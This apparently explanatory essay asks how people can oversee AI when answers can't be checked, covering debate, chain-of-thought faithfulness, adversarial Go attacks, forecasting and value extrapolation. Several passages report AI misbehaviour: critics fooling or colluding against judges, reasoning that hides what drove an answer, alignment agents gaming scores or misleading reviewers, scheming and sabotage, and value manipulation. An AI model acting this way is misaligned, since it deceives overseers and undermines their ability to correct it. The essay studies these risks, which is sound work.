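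Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the two conditions plausibly apply to people as well. In the experiments on cognitive surrender, many people adopted an AI's answer without checking it, and someone who treats a critic that way would gain little from it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further exchanges added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply did help a weak judge, but their critic had been trained to fool the judge.

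None of these 2026 experiments on judge hacking used human judges. The mathematics and programming problems also had answers that the researchers could check, though the judges did not see them. On a question of values or long-range forecasting, a judge would find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### Does a chain of thought show what drives the answer?

A reviewer who can't judge an answer might instead read the chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. If a rainfall forecast depends on a bad assumption about clouds, she might find the assumption there. This works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

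*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful if everything in the question that affects the answer does so through the chain of thought. Researchers often test this by adding a misleading hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the expert in its chain of thought, the chain of thought has left out something that changed the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time.

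*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research in which faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one of these studies, models trained to reason at length were much more faithful than models without that training, but the researchers tested only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps without inserting anything into the question. They cut a chain of thought off after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They considered a step important if adding it changed that share substantially. In one geometry problem, the model twice suggested that it might have made an error, in two sentences that look equally important on the page. The first changed nothing. The second led the model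 to find a wrong sign in the position of a point, and raised the share from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Language models that read the text could pick out the important steps somewhat better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was achievable. A model trained specially for this task did reasonably well when the final answer was wrong and poorly when it was right. That is more useful to a reviewer than the reverse, since she most needs help with wrong answers, but she would have to use the model without knowing which answers were wrong.

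Much of a model's chain of thought may also come after it has in effect settled on its answer. When Du and colleagues turned on a small model's reasoning mode, the share of responses in which it was likely to answer correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24 to 61 per cent, which accounted for most of its improvement. On the hardest problems, however, nearly every response contained at least one step that mattered. They also cite evidence that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model cannot reach the answer without it. If so, the text may be most informative on difficult questions, which include most of those beyond human experience.

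### Can people follow it?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influence later ones. They took chains of thought from two models on easy arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then showed eighty people with university degrees a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it. Each participant answered 50 such questions and earned more for doing well.

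Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40 per cent of the time. In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The model wrote something different only when the researchers removed a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though a reader might naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance.

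This is a demanding test, and a reviewer may not need to pass it. She can notice that a chain of thought misquotes a study or adds a column wrongly without knowing which sentence influenced which. The result is a bigger problem if she wants to conclude that an answer is sound because the reasoning seems to lead to it. A system may also learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable to whoever monitors it.

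Reasoning that is long or disordered is also harder to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people gave the original reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model a median of 3.46 for how easily they could follow each step, while summaries of the same reasoning scored 4.54. But a summary is easier to read partly because it leaves things out, and whoever writes it has to know which steps mattered.

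*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't rely on impressions. A weaker model reads the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and tries to finish the problem. If it succeeds, it could probably use what it read. Human experts could take the same test by continuing a half-finished analysis of a spraying schedule and seeing how far they get.

Most of these findings come from models that anyone can download, some of them very small, and may not apply to the leading commercial systems of late 2026. But they do show that readable reasoning can mislead a careful reader, so a developer who wants reviewers to rely on it should first show that it is faithful on the kind of question they will review.

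### Can oversight keep pace?

The case for optimism is that a human judge can get better help even if her own abilities don't improve. A stronger system makes errors that are harder to find, but it is also better at finding errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise and also became better critics. In the paper's own experiments, debate helped in the three most capable of the five pairs tested.

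Debate training is designed so that the judge's help can improve along with the system being judged. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used one model as both solver and critic. They think this gives debate a better chance than other remedies of still working as models advance. In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, debaters did not become more persuasive as they became more capable. If a critic can narrow a dispute to one calculation or quotation, the judge's task may stay about the same size even when the original question is harder.

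Better monitoring tools do not guarantee better oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Having AI systems do this research could narrow the gap by supplying monitoring tools and extra expertise, or widen it by creating more work that needs checking. A company might also be able to check its systems but decide not to, because checking takes time and money.

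The outcome of the race may depend on more than budgets. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which models such a race mathematically, suggests that researchers should also measure how much each additional unit of labour adds to oversight research and how quickly the problems in that field get harder. Nobody seems to have good estimates of either.

The optimistic case also assumes that the assistants will find the errors that matter and report them truthfully. If they don't, a human judge may never learn that there is anything to decide. The problem is easy to see in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which studies a judge who hears from two AI consultants. The paper assumes that when they agree, she almost always accepts their answer. This is realistic for a judge who knows less than either of them.

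Suppose each consultant is wrong on 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both give the same wrong answer only 1 per cent of the time. If half of each consultant's errors are shared, this rises to 5 per cent, and the judge accepts nearly all of those answers. Even great skill at settling disagreements wouldn't help her on those questions, because the consultants agree.

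Two AI systems can share an error by accident, for example because they learned from the same records, or on purpose. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. Kenton and colleagues report somewhat reassuring results. They instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions but rewarded successful attacks, and the critics learned to attack anyway. Developers can therefore give an assistant a strong incentive to disagree, although the same incentive led critics to quibble over the wording of problems and, when the judge was weak, to invent faults.

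*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that before anyone relies on an assistant, developers test whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The first test needs questions with known answers. An assistant could pass it on mathematics and programming and still share the forecasting system's mistake about the monsoon.

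## Can a partnership judge well when outcomes come late or only once?

If nobody can check a monsoon forecast until 30 years later, governments have to decide how far to trust whoever made it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's judgement deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often right. They mostly agreed, though they had expected not to.

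In their account, skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A fire commander recognizes a resemblance to fires he has seen before and senses that the building will collapse. This works only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions and could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't say how.

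Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because large historical developments depend on too many accidents.

Feeling sure of a judgement is little evidence that it is right. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was spreading the disease himself.

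Experts can also fail to notice where their skill ends. Intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. Success with short-term judgements can make them overconfident about long-term ones. A climatologist with an excellent record of forecasting the next season's rainfall could make the same mistake when predicting the thirtieth year of a spraying programme.

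### What a machine can learn from the past

Machines can do better than people where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which algorithms did better than human judges in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. They think algorithms do better when they do because algorithms detect faint patterns and apply them consistently. An AI system may therefore extract more information from the climate record than any climatologist could.

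But an algorithm also needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A spraying programme has no similar cases, and it is meant to change the conditions. The system could train on millions of simulated years, but its feedback would come from the simulation rather than from real outcomes.

The laws of physics will still hold on a cooled planet, but a pattern in the records, such as a link between spring sea temperatures and summer rain, might not.

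A human expert might still contribute by recognising that a situation is unlike anything she knows, which Kahneman and Klein regard as a mark of real expertise. They also want people to watch algorithms for signs that the environment has changed, but they acknowledge that people become less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions.

### Two judges with the same past

A second judge is most useful when the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose a climatologist and an AI system answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 150 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 22 questions.

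Now suppose that the past is a good guide to 900 of the questions and a bad one to the other 100. Each judge is wrong on 10 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, and the judges' errors are independent within each group.

| | Past is a good guide | Past misleads | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Each judge wrong | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 36 | 45 |
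| Both right | 729 | 16 | 745 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 69% | 5.7% |

The judges are exactly as accurate as before, but they are now both wrong twice as often. If p is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

Chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.15, a correlation of only 0.18 is enough to double the joint errors.

Governments that had tested the pair on familiar questions would have found that agreed answers are almost always right. But an unprecedented decision is more likely to be one where the past misleads, and on those questions most agreed answers are wrong. The judges failed together because they had learned from the same records, even though neither copied the other. A judge with other evidence, such as laboratory measurements of how the particles behave, would help more than another system trained on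 those records.

### Superhuman programs outside their experience

An AI system can be far better than people on familiar cases and still make errors that an amateur would avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to evaluate professionals' moves. They trained an opponent through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it query KataGo's network to predict the replies. The training used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own.

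The opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well beyond the best human players, although the opponent itself loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it searched so deeply that a single move could take over an hour on good home hardware.

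One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

So the human can get some cases right that the machine gets wrong (the opportunity Ω), even when the machine is a much stronger player. But enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. An automated search was needed to find it, and a clear final score to confirm it.

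*Adversarial policies in Go* lists five superhuman programs besides KataGo that are vulnerable to ring attacks, including Leela Zero and FineArt. A player who checked such a position with several of these programs might have gotten the same confident mistake each time.

Defences have worked only in part. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attack almost stopped working, but after further training the opponent was winning 47 per cent of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

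| Defence | Result against new attacks |
|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions | A new ring attack won 56% of games, even against very deep search |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | The last attacker won 42% of games, even against very deep search |
| A different type of neural network | Ring attacks still worked |

Another opponent won 91 per cent of games against a version with the extra practice, using an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The trick worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply, as did some ring attacks. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that one new attack on the program that had been through nine rounds won 81 per cent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096.

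Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak. An AI system that compares thousands of spraying schedules might search out weaknesses in the simulation without anyone intending it, even though the climate, unlike an opponent, doesn't look for them. The schedule with the best score may be good, or it may be one that the simulation scores too high, and a wider search gives the system more chances to find a schedule with an inflated score.

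### What forecasting tournaments can show

Forecasting is the nearest measurable test of judgement about the future. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.04, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

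AI assistants seem to help ordinary forecasters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast the answers to six questions. Some had an assistant that followed the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Others had an assistant instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Both groups were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a control group, whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts.

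Surprisingly, bad advice helped about as much as good advice. But when the researchers left out one unusual question, the gains were 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the bad one. With only six questions, one can change the result a great deal, so the trial is better evidence that assistants help than of why they help.

In 2025, the best human forecasters were still ahead of AI. On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 and the best language model 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. An AI system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a tournament where most entrants were people. Newer models are probably better,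 but the projection doesn't show that they have caught up.

Combining human and machine forecasts can help, and simply averaging them may be enough. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) reports that two language models became 17 to 28 per cent more accurate after seeing the median forecast of a human crowd, but that averaging the original human and machine forecasts did better still. This fits the experiments on AI assistance, in which people became less useful for correcting an AI after seeing its suggestions.

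Tournaments can't show whether any of these forecasters would be good at predicting events without precedent, because most tournament questions are answered within months and many resemble earlier ones. A forecaster who gives each of a thousand events a 2 per cent chance can check whether about 20 of them happen. If she gives the monsoon a 2 per cent chance of failing and it fails, she can't tell from that one result whether her estimate was wrong or she was unlucky.

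### Decisions that need less foresight

When nobody can make a reliable forecast, governments can look for a plan that depends less on one. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out a method that became known as robust decision making. Analysts simulate a plan in a very large number of possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, change the plan and try again. They look for a plan that does tolerably well across many futures, even if it is not the best in any.

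An invented example shows the difference this makes. The numbers are points of harm. A plan's regret in a given future is its harm minus the harm of the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Spraying leaves the monsoon intact | Spraying weakens it | Spraying makes it fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spraying | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Full programme | 10 | 40 | 200 | 140 |
| Slow start with a stopping rule | 30 | 45 | 70 | 20 |

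If the chances of the three futures are 50, 45 and 5 per cent, the full programme has the lowest average harm, at 33 points against 39 for the slow start. If they are 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the slow start is slightly better, at 40 points against 41. So the choice between them depends on whether the chance of failure is 5 or 10 per cent, which may be impossible to determine. The slow start has the smallest worst-case regret, which can be calculated without estimating the chances.

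An AI system could run far more simulations than analysts can, search for combinations of conditions in which a plan fails, and suggest changes. People would still have to decide how bad each kind of harm is. The method also offers no protection against futures the simulation can't produce.

Committing in stages lets decision-makers see some of the outcome before they make the whole decision, but only if they can still stop. Particles released into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet fall out within a year or two, so governments could end a young programme fairly safely. If greenhouse gas levels had risen for decades during the programme, the warming that the particles had offset would arrive within a few years of a sudden stop. The programme would become harder to reverse as it offset more warming, so governments could keep it reversible by limiting how much cooling it provides.

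A pilot test small enough to be safe may be too small to be informative. India's summer rainfall, for example, varies by about 10 per cent from year to year, so the uncertainty in an average over n years is about 10/√n per cent. A change should be about twice that size before anyone takes it seriously. Detecting a 5 per cent drop in rainfall would therefore take about 16 years of data, and a 2 per cent drop about 100.

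If an AI system could explain enough of the natural variation, for example from ocean temperatures, to halve the unexplained part, the waits would fall to about 4 and 25 years. This assumes that the spraying doesn't change the link between ocean temperatures and rain.

Kahneman and Klein recommend a quicker exercise, the premortem. Members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. This makes it easier to voice doubts that people tend to suppress once an organisation has committed to a plan. An AI system could add reasons the team had missed, preferably after everyone has written their own.

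### Can people and AI make stronger AI safe?

People and AI systems already work together on making more capable AI systems safe, a problem without precedent. If they wrongly conclude that a new system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after deployment, and the harm could be permanent.

Some of this research has measurable targets. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults in language models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or stating something the model has private reason to think untrue. For each fault, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote down a method before seeing any results, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. The score on each test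 was

Share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a method raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 80 out of 100, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests. Because the geometric mean multiplies these shares together, a method that closes none of the gap on one test gets zero overall.

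On all ten faults, the leading method also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers then selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers compared the agents with 28 experienced people, who spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

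Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how well they did. In a fairer test, 30 runs that started from a human idea performed similarly to 30 that did not. In this study, people seem to have contributed most by choosing the faults and building good tests for them.

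Even with clear targets, the agents sometimes cheated. Monitors confirmed this in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the AI reviewer. The count excludes any cheating the monitors missed.

The study provides good evidence that AI agents can help fix faults that people know how to measure. It provides much less evidence about faults nobody has thought of, since there is no test for them. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

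### When nobody can grade the research

Open-ended safety research requires judging which experiments matter and what they imply about a system that doesn't exist yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could get these judgments badly wrong even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Training agents on human approval would leave the mistakes that people are worst at spotting. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" when the model being tested could read the name and learn the test's purpose.

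Their other concern is correlated evidence. Suppose that ten papers by the same AI system each report evidence that the next system is safe. If the odds were even at the start and each paper independently doubled the odds of safety, the chance that the system is unsafe would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all ten papers depend on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. If there is still a 10 per cent chance that this assumption is false, and the papers would then tell us nothing, the risk is

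0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about fifty times higher, although no paper has reported its results incorrectly. Human reviewers who share the assumption would not catch the problem either.

Other sciences recover from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments helped persuade them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not get the chance to correct an error that leads someone to deploy a dangerous system, but they don't measure how often such errors would occur.

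Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful. He argues that people only need to build AI systems that can safely do research as well as the best human experts, and those systems could then help them build a safe superintelligence. If people could eventually build a safe superintelligence alone, they should also be able to build these systems, the easier task.

How well people can grade the research depends on its type. The goal of some is to improve a number, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which experts interpret experiments and test predictions, and they have a good record of telling strong work from weak. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. His examples of such fields are philosophy and futurism, which have produced much less agreement.

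He proposes automating the work that people can grade, then using it to improve how they grade the rest. AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on debate, on detecting deception and on how a model's behaviour carries over from one task to another. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the grading problem, because they want AI to do other work that is hard to assess, such as business strategy. But he accepts that they may solve it too late, and that mistakes in safety research could do far more harm.

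People can also judge research by how it was produced. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. Similarly, researchers could train an AI system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones whose answers they can still check. Success would be some reason to trust it on even harder problems.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because nobody can directly measure whether the skill has carried over to work that nobody can grade. This seems to be the main point of disagreement, and the August study doesn't settle it because all its tasks had scores. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on finished research projects whose results appeared after the systems' training data ended. That would give people and machines the practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein call for, although the known results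 all concern weaker systems than the ones that matter most.

Both sides' arguments are harder to make if an AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. It could behave well on every task that people can grade while sabotaging the others or withholding good ideas. Carlsmith thinks people might prevent or detect scheming, or get useful work from a scheming system anyway, though he calls the last option quite scary. He also considers it extremely important to restrain the development of more capable AI, because even safe and skilled automated researchers could run out of time.

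## Who decides when people do not know what they should want?

Some choices remain unsettled even after people have learned every relevant fact, because they have not decided what they want. A monsoon forecast is different because it will turn out right or wrong, even if governments have to wait 30 years to find out.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on making advanced AI safe, gives an example of someone who lacks a fact. Fred knows he wants a diamond, but he asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is inside. A helper who knows it is in box B can tell him, and Fred will ask for box B instead.

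Suppose a society is choosing the temperament of its future members, and an AI system can predict the results perfectly. A calmer population would commit half as much violence, and a more ambitious one would make three times as many scientific discoveries. The forecast would settle some arguments. A citizen who favoured ambition only because she expected it to end poverty might change her mind if the forecast showed it would not. But another citizen could accept every prediction and still not know how much peace to give up for more discoveries.

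### Choosing for a changed self

The choice would also change the people who have to live with it. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies personal decisions of this kind. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), she imagines that Dracula offers someone the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have already accepted and love their new lives, but they say nobody can understand the appeal beforehand. The person can't tell whether the friends have discovered something valuable or the bite has changed what they want.

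Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and also changes what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses surgery that gives someone a new sense, which some people have to decide on for others as well as for themselves.

In the standard theory of rational choice, a person works out the expected value of each option and picks the highest:

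Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Each p is the probability of an outcome, and each v is its value to her. In an interview with The Good Men Project, Paul agrees that this works for choosing an ice cream flavour. But someone deciding whether to become a parent based on what it would be like can't fill in v, because she can find that out only by becoming one. Parenthood may also change her preferences, so even if somebody told her the right v, it might be the value to a person she has not yet become.

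The argument applies only to decisions that depend on what the new life would be like. A woman who avoids pregnancy because it would endanger her health already has the information she needs.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can treat the value they would place on an experience as one more uncertainty. If most parents who resemble a woman considering motherhood are glad they had children, that is evidence that she would be too, and an AI system could find thousands of such parents. Paul answers that she can know the likely amounts of joy and stress without knowing what the experience is like. Those estimates may be enough for many decisions, but nobody has the data to make them for people whose temperament a society chose.

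Changing preferences are harder to handle. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person give some weight to her present values and some to the values she would have later. The table applies this idea to the choice of temperament, using invented scores for how good each society would be.

| Who gives the points | Calm society | Ambitious society |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens today | 60 | 55 |
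| Citizens who would live in it | 80 | 90 |

If w is the weight on the future citizens' values, the calm society scores 60 + 20w and the ambitious one 55 + 35w. The calm society scores higher when w is below one-third, and the ambitious one when w is above it. A perfect forecast could supply all four numbers in the table, but not w. Giving all the weight to the future citizens' values is risky too, because the highest score might then go to a society whose members would be pleased with anything. The comparison also works only if a point means the same to people with different temperaments.

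Paul's answer is that people can choose for the sake of discovery. Someone can decide whether she wants to find out who she would become as a parent, without knowing whether she would enjoy it. This seems a reasonable way to run one's own life. But 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) points out that such changes are not always for the better, since war might make some people kinder and others more callous. A government would need a stronger reason than curiosity to choose the temperament of people who cannot refuse.

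### Extrapolating what people would want

Yudkowsky proposed that a very capable AI system should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. He called the result coherent extrapolated volition. The system would model each person in detail, predict how their wishes would develop, and act on the wishes that the improved versions of these people shared.

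For example, suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The system's model shows that Fred made up this reason and wants to kill Steve because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who does not hate. The system predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it does not count the killing as something Fred wants.

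Yudkowsky expected many predictions to be less clear. He used "spread" for wishes the system can't predict, "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. When there was too much spread and muddle, the system was supposed to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent, so agreement would not mean a simple majority. The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky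 came to doubt whether these rules should be built in from the start, because they could make the system too hard to replace. He wanted the system to start by finding out what procedure people would prefer to this one.

The proposal assumes that people's wishes to be better would lead to good outcomes, and Yudkowsky admitted he was not sure of this. It also assumes that enough of the improved wishes would agree. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the main problems that human values might not converge. Two copies of the same person might read the same books in a different order and end up with different values, even though neither was wrong about any fact.

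This objection is especially strong when the choice is about temperament. If citizens have not decided whether they wish to be calm or ambitious, the system has no basis for predicting what they would want as the people they wish to be. For such cases, Yudkowsky advised leaving options open and waiting for people to decide.

### A person with unlimited help

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, proposed that an AI system pursue whatever values a simulated human would settle on after thinking with unlimited computing power. The system would not have to run the simulation, only to reason about how it would end. Christiano thought this was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

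Christiano summarises the idea in *Formalizing value extrapolation*. In the attached discussion, he expects the simulated person to begin by creating a pleasant place to work and perhaps a community of colleagues. One critic replied that she would have to keep her own values from drifting the whole time, and that this is far too hard for one person. Christiano noted that someone who realised she was hypothetical might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

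A later proposal, *Implementing our considered judgment*, gives the person only a few days per question but lets her ask an oracle, J, anything she likes. J immediately returns the answer she would have reached after spending those days on that question, also with access to J. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes describes this kind of arrangement as a person putting sub-questions to copies of herself, who can do the same with more copies. If each person asked ten questions, with three levels of copies, 1,111 people would be working on the problem.

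Let R(Q, J) be the person's answer to question Q when she can consult J. Then J gives her considered judgement if, for every question,

J(Q) = R(Q, J)

This means more thinking with J's help would not change any answer. Suppose she wants to know whether White can win a game of chess from some position. She lists White's possible moves and asks J about the position after each one. Her copies do the same until they reach checkmate or a draw, which they can recognise. She would then get the right answer about a game far too complex for her to analyse alone.

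In practice, a prediction program would play the part of J. In Christiano's example, it predicts the person's answer 99 per cent of the time. The other 1 per cent of the time, she works on the question herself and the program learns from her answer.

The method assumes that the person is wise enough to ask useful questions and recognise good answers. Christiano points out that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be no better than his first reaction, however many copies of himself he could consult. Adults have an advantage because they know to ask how they should approach a question, but questions about the distant future might be as far beyond adults as political economy is beyond the child.

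A more basic objection is that answers can be consistent without being right. Suppose the person decides whether calm is better than ambition by asking J that same question and repeating its reply. Her answer then matches J's whether J says yes or no, so both versions of J satisfy the equation. Christiano also worries about an answer so persuasive that everyone who reads it passes it on. He suggests very close scrutiny of the reasoning, or rules that stop questions from leading back to themselves. These could prevent circular answers, but a question about ultimate values may not break down into smaller ones. After the copies have dealt with all the facts, one of them still has to decide how to weigh peace against discovery.

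### A long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord would give this work to real people. In *The Precipice* (2020), he proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of destroying itself, then take a long time to work out what kind of future would be best, while most people get on with their lives. Humanity would need enough confidence in the general direction before each irreversible step, but not a final answer. AI systems could help by finding neglected arguments and showing people what their principles imply.

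This long reflection assumes that free and patient argument tends to improve people's values. The abolition of slavery is some evidence that it can. But people judge past moral change by the values they hold now, so they would probably see progress however they had come to hold them.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that one determined group could end the reflection by acting early, and that stopping every such group might take something like a world government, which could then be hard to remove. This seems the most serious problem with the proposal, because people would have to accept a powerful authority before agreeing on what it should be for.

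Waiting also has consequences, because children continue to be born with the present temperament while a society debates whether to change it. Reversible commitments can reduce the downsides of waiting, as they can when a forecast is uncertain, but they can't undo a person's having grown up with a particular temperament.

### When values meet unfamiliar situations

All these proposals depend on human judgement at some point. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries that this judgement may fail under distribution shift, as machine-learning systems can. People's values developed in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range their reactions may be close to random.

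He asks what someone should do if a computer game accidentally produced creatures that seemed conscious. Switching the game off might seem wrong, but it is unclear whether it would be acceptable if the game was saved first or if an identical copy was running on another machine. Leaving the game running might also be wrong, since it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere. Most people have no experience that would help them answer.

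An AI system meant to help could make this worse. If it searches for whatever a person likes most, it may find things that appeal to her because of a flaw in her judgement, just as a system trained on approval can exploit its judge's errors. It might also give her a moral argument that is wrong but extremely convincing.

Other people could use AI systems to change her values deliberately. Dai thinks this kind of manipulation is easier to carry out than to defend against. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the new belief, but nobody has a reliable test that separates manipulation from useful information. People who are sure of their values can tell their AI systems to block every outside argument, but people who are still working out their values would lose the discussion they need.

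A person can regret a choice she made under pressure or after hearing only one side, and so judge by her own standards that her values failed. This doesn't require an independent standard, though some people doubt that values can fail because there may not be one. People can partly protect themselves by checking a theory against their feelings and their feelings against careful reasoning. For example, someone whose theory of society requires mass killing has a good reason to doubt the theory. It is uncertain whether such checks would work against a very capable persuader.

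### What the persuasion experiments measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the test against professional canvassers. The researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically each held about 10,000 conversations for various causes in their careers. In written conversations, the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 7.5).

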